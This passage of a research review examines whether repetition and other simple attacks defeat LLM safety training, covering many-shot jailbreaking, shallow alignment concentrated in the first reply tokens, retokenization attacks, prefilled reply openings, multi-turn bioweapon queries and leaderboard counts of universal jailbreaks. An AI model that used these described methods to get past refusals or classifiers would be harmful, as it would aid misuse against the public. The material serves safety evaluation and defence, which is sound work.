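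| 30 random nouns | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 30 words related to the noun | 0.031 | 0.012 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| 30 copies of "table" | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The noun was less likely after thirty copies than after a few, but still far more likely than with no copies, so the model was still responding to the repeated word.

Wang concludes that exact repetition of the word causes the rise and fall. The table establishes this for the rise, since nothing else in it raised the probability nearly as much. It is weaker evidence about the fall, because a word whose probability starts near zero can't fall much further. A better comparison would keep three copies of the noun and add 27 other words.

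In a smaller experiment that came closer to this, stating the answer clearly removed most of the decline. The prompt gave the noun as an answer once, followed by up to 30 more words. When those words were random nouns or copies of "table", the average probability did not rise and then fall, so length alone does not seem to be the cause. When they were copies of the noun itself, the probability dropped slightly in three of the four models, by about 0.06 to 0.14. But it rose overall in ModernBERT-large, from 0.622 after one extra copy to 0.740 after 30, and in OLMo-2-7B, from 0.270 to 0.622.

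Total attention to the repeated words grew as copies were added, so a loss of attention does not explain the fall. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the last layer's total attention to them rose from 11% with three copies to 47% with 30, although each copy received less. The total also grew strongly in Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-2-7B. The decline also appeared after openings that called for the repeated word, so it is not simply due to the model predicting a new word in a new sentence. Attention heads that suppress a repeated word might contribute, as they do with repeated names, but Wang did not test for them.

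Instruction training did not remove the effect. The average drop was 0.461 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.549 in its instruction-trained version, which had the larger drop with all five sentence openings. The comparison covers one pair of models, and Wang tested the trained one without its usual chat format. With the main opening, the larger drop also came from a higher peak, 0.209 compared with 0.134, and after 30 copies the noun was no less likely in the trained model than in the base model. (The paper gives the trained model's figure as 0.155 in one place and 0.115 in another; the base model's was 0.106.) The result does not show that instruction training makes a model more resistant to repetition.

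### How far repetition can persuade

One extra table changed the preferences of all 13 models in the study by Schuster and colleagues, but some answers in the study by Hu and colleagues stayed the same even after hundreds of repetitions. The strength of the models' initial preferences may explain the difference. The tables described fictional people and places, so the models had no prior knowledge that conflicted with them. The questions in the study by Hu and colleagues mostly concerned real facts, and the models probably strongly favoured some of their original answers over the alternatives.

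On this view, repeating a claim has a limited effect, and much of it comes from the early repetitions. Gumaan's results with failed tool calls fit this too, since a second identical failure had a large effect and a third added little. To predict whether repetition will change an answer, one therefore needs to know how strongly the model favours its original answer and where the copies come in the prompt. The number of copies alone is a poor guide, and Wang's results show that more copies can even make the repeated word less likely.

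None of these experiments measured refusals. Leviathan and colleagues scored ordinary test questions, Hu and colleagues compared two short answers, and Wang recorded the probability of a single noun. Several of the models were base models with no safety training to override. The tasks also differ from a jailbreak because a prompt that keeps asserting "Sydney" supplies the word that the model needs to copy. A model given a repeated harmful request would have to stop refusing and then write the answer itself.

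## By the end of 2026: what the findings imply for safety training against simple attacks

A low-sophistication attack requires no access to the model's parameters, no automated search for a working prompt, little money and little technical knowledge, so almost anyone could carry it out. Typing one word thousands of times meets all these conditions. Many-shot jailbreaking comes close, but it requires hundreds of examples and, for the basic version, an API that accepts an invented conversation.

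An attack can be easy without being serious. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a scale from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that rates jailbreaks by their scope and the capability they give an attacker, as well as by how easy they are to deploy.

The findings on repetition invite the conclusion that safety training is thin. The argument has four premises.

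1. Repetitive prompts make models comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse.
2. Almost anyone can write such prompts.
3. The prompts succeed because of a weakness in the safety training, and not because of the model's design or the prompt's length.
4. Training with this weakness has changed only the surface of the model's behaviour.

The premise about ease is mostly true, for the reasons above. The others need more care.

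### Which prompts lead to harmful compliance

Repeating a single token mostly produces nonsense. In 2023 it also made ChatGPT leak memorised text, which was a privacy failure, but the model was not agreeing to a harmful request. The experiments with repeated claims measured answers to ordinary questions, so they don't show whether repetition can overcome a refusal.

The argument depends almost entirely on many-shot jailbreaking, because it does produce harmful compliance. This makes the case narrower than it first appears, since those prompts repeat a behaviour, usually with different text each time.

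### Faults in the design and faults in the training

A prompt can defeat safety training without revealing much about it. Base models, which have had no safety training, also diverge when a prompt repeats tokens. In LLaMA-2, the cause appears to be the neurons that turn the first token into an attention sink. Dilution of attention affects any transformer that uses softmax attention. Tests of these failures therefore measure the architecture more than the training. Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* that long harmless text alone can weaken refusals, so researchers who compare a long repetitive prompt with a short plain one may mistake an effect of length for an effect of repetition.

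Still, training can sometimes make up for a fault in the design. Xu and colleagues trained a model to find repeated sentences less likely, and Ackerman and Panickssery largely stopped bad examples from having a cumulative effect. If the right training examples would have prevented a failure, then the failure is evidence about the original training. This applies to many-shot jailbreaking, at least at the lengths tested, but nobody has shown that it applies to repeated-token divergence.

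### Two ways for safety training to fail

The best-known account of what goes wrong in training comes from Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*. They describe two failure modes.

Safety training can fail because of competing objectives. A model learns to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to be safe, and a prompt can make these objectives conflict so that the first two override safety. Safety training can also fail because of mismatched generalization, in which a prompt is unlike anything in the safety training but the model still understands it because pretraining covered a far wider range of text.

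Wei and colleagues designed attacks around these ideas and tried them on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. They assumed the attacker could only send chat messages and could not edit the system prompt or the conversation history. The attacks succeeded on all 32 requests in a set based on the developers' own safety tests, and on more than 96% of all the requests tested.

These models are long out of date, but the two failure modes still help explain many-shot jailbreaking. The examples make the model's tendency to continue a pattern compete with its tendency to refuse, and a prompt with hundreds of them is unlike the short conversations that probably make up most safety training. Ackerman and Panickssery's training succeeded, which suggests that the unfamiliarity of the input matters.

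Wei and colleagues argued that making models larger would not solve either problem. A larger model can process more kinds of unusual input, so the gap between what it can do and what its safety training covers may widen. They called for "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect.

### When the refusal signal fails to appear

Unusual input is hard to study with ordinary jailbreaks, because they also change the prompt's meaning. Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob avoided this in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (November 2026) by changing only how the text was split into tokens. A tokenizer normally splits text in one fixed way, but its vocabulary allows many others. The word "repetition" could be one token, two halves or ten single letters.

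In one test, OLMo-2-7B, a small open model, gave no unsafe replies to 200 harmful requests that were split into tokens in the normal way. When an automated search chose how to split them, the model gave unsafe replies to 40% of the requests.

To find out what had changed inside the model, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the hidden state at the end of the prompt to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. With normal tokens, the probe identified every harmful request. Its accuracy fell to 60.3% with random unusual splits and to 31.7% with the splits the search had found. Another probe, for the topic of a request, was about as accurate with the search's splits as with random ones. The search's splits had therefore weakened the refusal signal in particular, while the model kept much of its information about the topic.

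The rest of the refusal mechanism still worked. When the researchers added the missing signal back to the model's hidden states for 80 requests it had answered unsafely, it refused 78.7% of them. Adding a random vector of the same size caused no refusals.

Wolf and colleagues then tried consistency training, which teaches a model to treat an unusually split prompt the same way as the normal version. The table shows two forms, one that matches the model's output probabilities and one that matches its hidden states.

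| Training | Unsafe replies under attack | Probe accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 31.7% |
| Matching outputs, harmless prompts only | 31.5% | 33.3% |
| Matching outputs, harmful and harmless prompts | 2.0% | 92.1% |
| Matching hidden states, harmful and harmless prompts | 3.8% | 98.4% |

The trained models refused about as many harmless requests as before, though they lost some accuracy on standard benchmarks. They also became more resistant to requests with spelling errors, which the training had not included. Resistance to other kinds of attack improved with some versions of the method and got worse with others.

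On this evidence, the original safety training had built a working refusal mechanism, but too narrow a range of inputs could activate it. More training fixed this, provided it included harmful requests.

The study did not test repetition, and its evidence about hidden states comes from one small model. Its attack is also not a simple one to use against an ordinary chatbot, because the attacker must control the tokens directly. But many-shot prompts may weaken the same signal. Chen and colleagues found that as bad examples accumulated, the hidden state of a harmful request moved towards the region typical of harmless requests.

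### Safety in the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes how a reply begins. Their paper provides the best evidence for the premise that safety training changes only the surface.

Refusals tend to begin the same way. On a set of 330 harmful requests, 96.1% of the replies from Llama-2-7B-Chat started with one of two stock phrases. Qi and colleagues then had base models continue replies that began with the opening words of a refusal. The table shows how often the replies were harmful. The last column covers five different refusal openings.

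| Model | No opening supplied | Refusal opening supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base | 68.6% | 2.1% to 16.4% |
| Llama-2-7B, safety-trained | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-7B, base | 85.4% | 1.0% to 14.1% |
| Gemma-7B, safety-trained | 2.1% | 0% |

When its response began with the most effective refusal, a base model was nearly as safe as a safety-trained one. It had learned from pretraining that people who begin by refusing rarely go on to help. A developer could make a model look safe just by making it likely to open with a refusal.

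To check whether real training does this, the team compared trained models with their base versions at each position in a harmful reply. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ:

```
D = p₁·log(p₁/q₁) + p₂·log(p₂/q₂) + …
```

Each *p* is the trained model's probability for one possible next token, and each *q* is the base model's. Suppose there are only two possible tokens. If the trained model gives them probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 and the base model gives them 0.10 and 0.90, D is 2.16. If the trained model gives them 0.60 and 0.40 and the base model gives them 0.55 and 0.45, D is 0.005. In the real models, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

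Qi and colleagues suggest a reason for this. People who write training examples rarely write a reply that begins to help with something harmful and then stops. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so there is almost no chance to train it to recover from one.

An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose a reply can be harmful only if it starts by complying. The chance of harm is then:

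```
P(harm) = P(compliant opening) × P(harm, given a compliant opening)
```

| Training | Harm after a compliant opening | P(harm) if 0.1% of replies open that way | P(harm) if 50% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 80% | 0.08% | 40% |
| Deep | 5% | 0.005% | 2.5% |

Both models would look safe in ordinary use and differ only when something in the prompt makes a compliant opening likely. Many-shot prompts may do this, since every example shows an assistant that starts by complying. That would also fit Anil and colleagues' finding that safety training raised the starting point of the curve without changing its slope, but Qi and colleagues did not analyse attacks that use repetition.

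Developers can make safety training deeper by adding examples in which a reply starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. These examples made models more robust against several common attacks. Ackerman and Panickssery's training data had a similar form, with a run of bad replies followed by a good one, so both methods taught models to recover after a bad start.

### What an opening calls up

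If the opening of a reply has this much influence, it should matter even in a model without safety training. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (October 2026), Wang, Dravid and colleagues tested this on Olmo-3-7B, a base model. When a reply began with an apology, the model refused both harmful and harmless requests. They also tested two versions of another opening, which used the same everyday word and differed only in punctuation and spacing. The model replied harmfully to 42.4% of unsafe requests with one version and 0.2% with the other.

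The team thinks each opening triggers behaviour that followed it in the training data. Its best evidence is an experiment with mathematics problems. In one stage of training, "okay" often came before careful reasoning, so the researchers replaced it with "chicken" throughout that stage. When given "chicken" as the opening, the retrained model solved 37.2% of the problems, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited text.

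For refusals, they compared the model's hidden states with those produced by different kinds of training documents rather than running such an experiment. The apology moved the hidden states towards refusal text, as expected. But both versions of the everyday word moved them towards reasoning text, even though one led to far more harm. The link to particular training data is therefore weaker for safety than for mathematics.

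The study also suggests that training which acts on the first few tokens is not necessarily superficial. When the team trained Olmo-3-7B on mathematics with reinforcement learning, most of the change again appeared in the first two tokens. Reinforcement learning can greatly improve this model's results, as a released version scored 75% on the test, compared with 42% for the base model. But the base model scored 78% when given two suitable opening tokens. A small change at the start of a reply can therefore have a large and useful effect, as long as the opening stays in place.

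Some of what a model learns about harm also lasts beyond the opening of a reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of an assistant's turn at various points in a reply. The hidden states at these tokens differed between harmful and harmless replies, and the difference was clearer further into the text. The model apparently still represents a reply as harmful, but this does not reliably make it stop.

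The premise is therefore partly right, because safety training can leave harmful abilities in place and rely heavily on the opening of the response to block them. But the model recognises harm more deeply than its refusals suggest. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training as shallow, and proposes a model that assesses the conversation before it commits to an answer. According to Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*, Prateek Mittal, who worked on the study by Qi and colleagues, considers deeper training necessary but not sufficient for stronger defences.

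### Filters, and what a jailbreak costs in capability

Even a model with shallow safety training may be hard to misuse, because many companies put classifiers around their models. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, say that such safeguards push attackers towards more complex jailbreaks. That complexity might also help defenders, because a model that has to decode a cipher or keep up an elaborate role may give worse answers.

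The study, which Anthropic published in May 2026, measured this loss with 28 jailbreaks and five sets of science questions:

```
relative loss = (normal accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) / normal accuracy
```

When jailbroken, Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model tested, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost only 7.7% when it reasoned at maximum effort. If both models normally scored 80%, they would score 53.5% and 73.8% after these losses. Stronger models were better at decoding ciphers, and they lost little accuracy under jailbreaks that didn't use ciphers. Longer jailbreaks tended to reduce accuracy more, and accuracy fell more on tasks that required reasoning than on those that mainly required recall.

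These were multiple-choice questions, so the losses may differ in longer projects. In a preliminary test on a task that required a series of actions, a version of Opus 4.6 lost an average of 40%.

Zhu and colleagues treat the shift towards complex attacks as background and do not test it directly, but one of their results supports it. They measured how often each of 28 jailbreaks got harmful biology requests past Anthropic's classifier, and most almost never did. The most effective one used an automated search, so it does not count as a low-sophistication attack. It got past the classifier 92% to 100% of the time with less than a 5% loss in accuracy.

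The classifier can therefore stop many known jailbreaks, including complex ones, but developers cannot count on a jailbroken model being less capable. If a simple attack gets through to a strong model, the attacker will probably receive a good answer.

### How the models of 2026 withstand simple attacks

In May 2024, researchers at what is now the UK AI Security Institute found four of the most widely used chatbots "highly vulnerable" to basic jailbreaks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*. By July 2026, results varied widely by company.

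That month, the research organisation FAR.AI tested flagship models from four companies (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). FAR.AI built the attacks from 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from public sources, and did not adjust any attack to the model's replies. One building block was a short technique similar to many-shot jailbreaking that used invented examples of earlier compliance.

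The team called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one dangerous field, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. The table shows how many universal jailbreaks they found among 1,000 random combinations of building blocks and 500 chosen by an expert. The costs for the last two models come from FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

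| Model | Random combinations that worked | Expert combinations that worked | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 | 385 of 500 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 | 231 of 500 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 | more than $14,000 |

The figures for Grok and Gemini may be too low. In a check against human judgements, the automated graders missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks and wrongly counted only 2.3% of failed ones as successful.

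Newer models were not always safer. Grok 4.5 had none of the ten universal jailbreaks for biology that experts had found in Grok 4.3, but it had more overall than Grok 4.3 in the random test.

The two zeros are good evidence that simple attacks no longer work reliably on the best-protected products. They are weaker evidence about safety training, because the team tested complete services, and classifiers may have blocked some of the attacks.

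Anyone can run open-weight models without the developer's filters, which allows a closer look at their training. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, November 2026) reported that this Chinese model complied with only 0.3% of harmful requests made directly, but with up to 99.4% when the researchers supplied the opening of its reply. This is what Qi and colleagues would have predicted two years and several generations of models earlier. In May 2026, FAR.AI had found a similar weakness in another Chinese model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. According to *Security Stress Test* (2026), low-skill attackers got past its safeguards 98% to 100% of the time, and a public jailbreak for its predecessor still worked unchanged.

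Some closed models also have a problem when someone else writes the start of their reply. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model resists misuse better than Sonnet 4.6 did, but does slightly worse in this situation.

Attacks spread over several messages also remain effective. Constantin (2026) reports in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* that Cisco researchers got biological weapons information from major chatbots within five turns, with success rates of up to 88%. Such attacks can work even on a model with no known universal jailbreak, because it may refuse most requests and still answer some.

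Jailbreaking has also become harder for human experts. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and finds that a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took 40 times as much expert time to find in the later model. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours. But AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, and the improvement is uneven. In the FAR.AI talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the speaker says that companies have concentrated on a subset of dangerous requests, and that his team can still get past the safeguards for some others in about ten minutes.

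### Average and worst-case robustness

These results can seem contradictory because they measure different things. Average robustness is the fraction of attacks that a model resists. Worst-case robustness is how well it resists the attack that works best against it. The worst case matters more when an attacker can keep trying and share whatever works.

*aiXamine* (2026) shows how much the two can differ. It scores models out of 100 on how well they resist fixed jailbreaks, requests in code, and an adaptive attack that changes in response to the model's replies. A higher score means a safer model.

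| Model | Fixed jailbreaks | Requests in code | Adaptive attack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | 99.52 | 99.88 | 96.00 | 98.46 |
| GPT-5 | 98.82 | 96.80 | 75.00 | 90.21 |
| Grok 4.1 | 99.10 | 97.12 | 38.00 | 78.07 |
| Gemini 3 | 94.90 | 96.15 | 20.00 | 70.35 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.72 | 99.65 | 99.00 | 99.46 |

Grok 4.1 did slightly better than GPT-5 against fixed jailbreaks but scored only about half as much against the adaptive attack. A developer who tested only fixed attacks would have missed this weakness.

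Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, scored high against all three kinds of attack. If it was tested without external filters, its training alone was enough to resist them. That would be evidence against the view that safety training is always thin, though Kimi's results show that a model can refuse almost all direct harmful requests and still fail when someone else writes the start of its reply.

The lowest score in a row can still overstate worst-case robustness. Suppose two attacks each succeed on a different 10% of requests. The model resists each attack 90% of the time, but someone who tries both will succeed on 20% of requests.

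A test that finds no working attacks has limits too, because it can miss attacks that exist. If one in a thousand of FAR.AI's combinations worked against a model, a random sample of 1,000 would still miss all of them 37% of the time. With more than 100 million possible combinations, that rate would mean more than 100,000 working attacks. Timm and colleagues add that meeting their standard does not guarantee security, because it leaves out some jailbreak methods, some kinds of harm and failures other than misuse.

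### A fair test of repetition

To isolate the effect of repetition on refusals, researchers could put the same harmful request after several kinds of text of equal length.

| Text before the request | Compare with | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Varied harmless text | No added text | Length |
| One harmless passage repeated | Varied harmless text | Repeated wording |
| Varied harmless dialogues | Varied harmless text | Dialogue format |
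| Varied examples of harmful compliance | Varied harmless dialogues | Repeated behaviour |
| One such example repeated | Varied examples of harmful compliance | Exact copies or different examples |

The wording and position of the request, the system prompt, the amount of reasoning, the sampling settings and the number of attempts would all have to stay the same, because a change in any of them might explain a difference in results. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) warns that such choices can make it hard to tell whether one system is more robust than another.

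The judge that decides whether a reply is harmful also has to stay the same. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared seven models. Llama-3.1-8B looked the most vulnerable under a rule-based judge, while Mistral-7B looked the most vulnerable under a judge that assessed the content. A judge for repetitive prompts would also need to distinguish nonsense from compliance, or it might count divergence as a successful jailbreak.

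Researchers could separate the effects of training from those of architecture by running the same prompts on a model before and after its safety training. If repetition changed the probability of a harmful reply in the same way in both versions, the training would not have altered that effect. They would also need to test the model with and without its filters, since a filter that catches long repetitive prompts could hide a weakness in the model.

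The results should include the worst case as well as the average. They should also cover prompt lengths up to the full context window, because many-shot attacks on Claude 2.0 hardly worked until the prompts were long.
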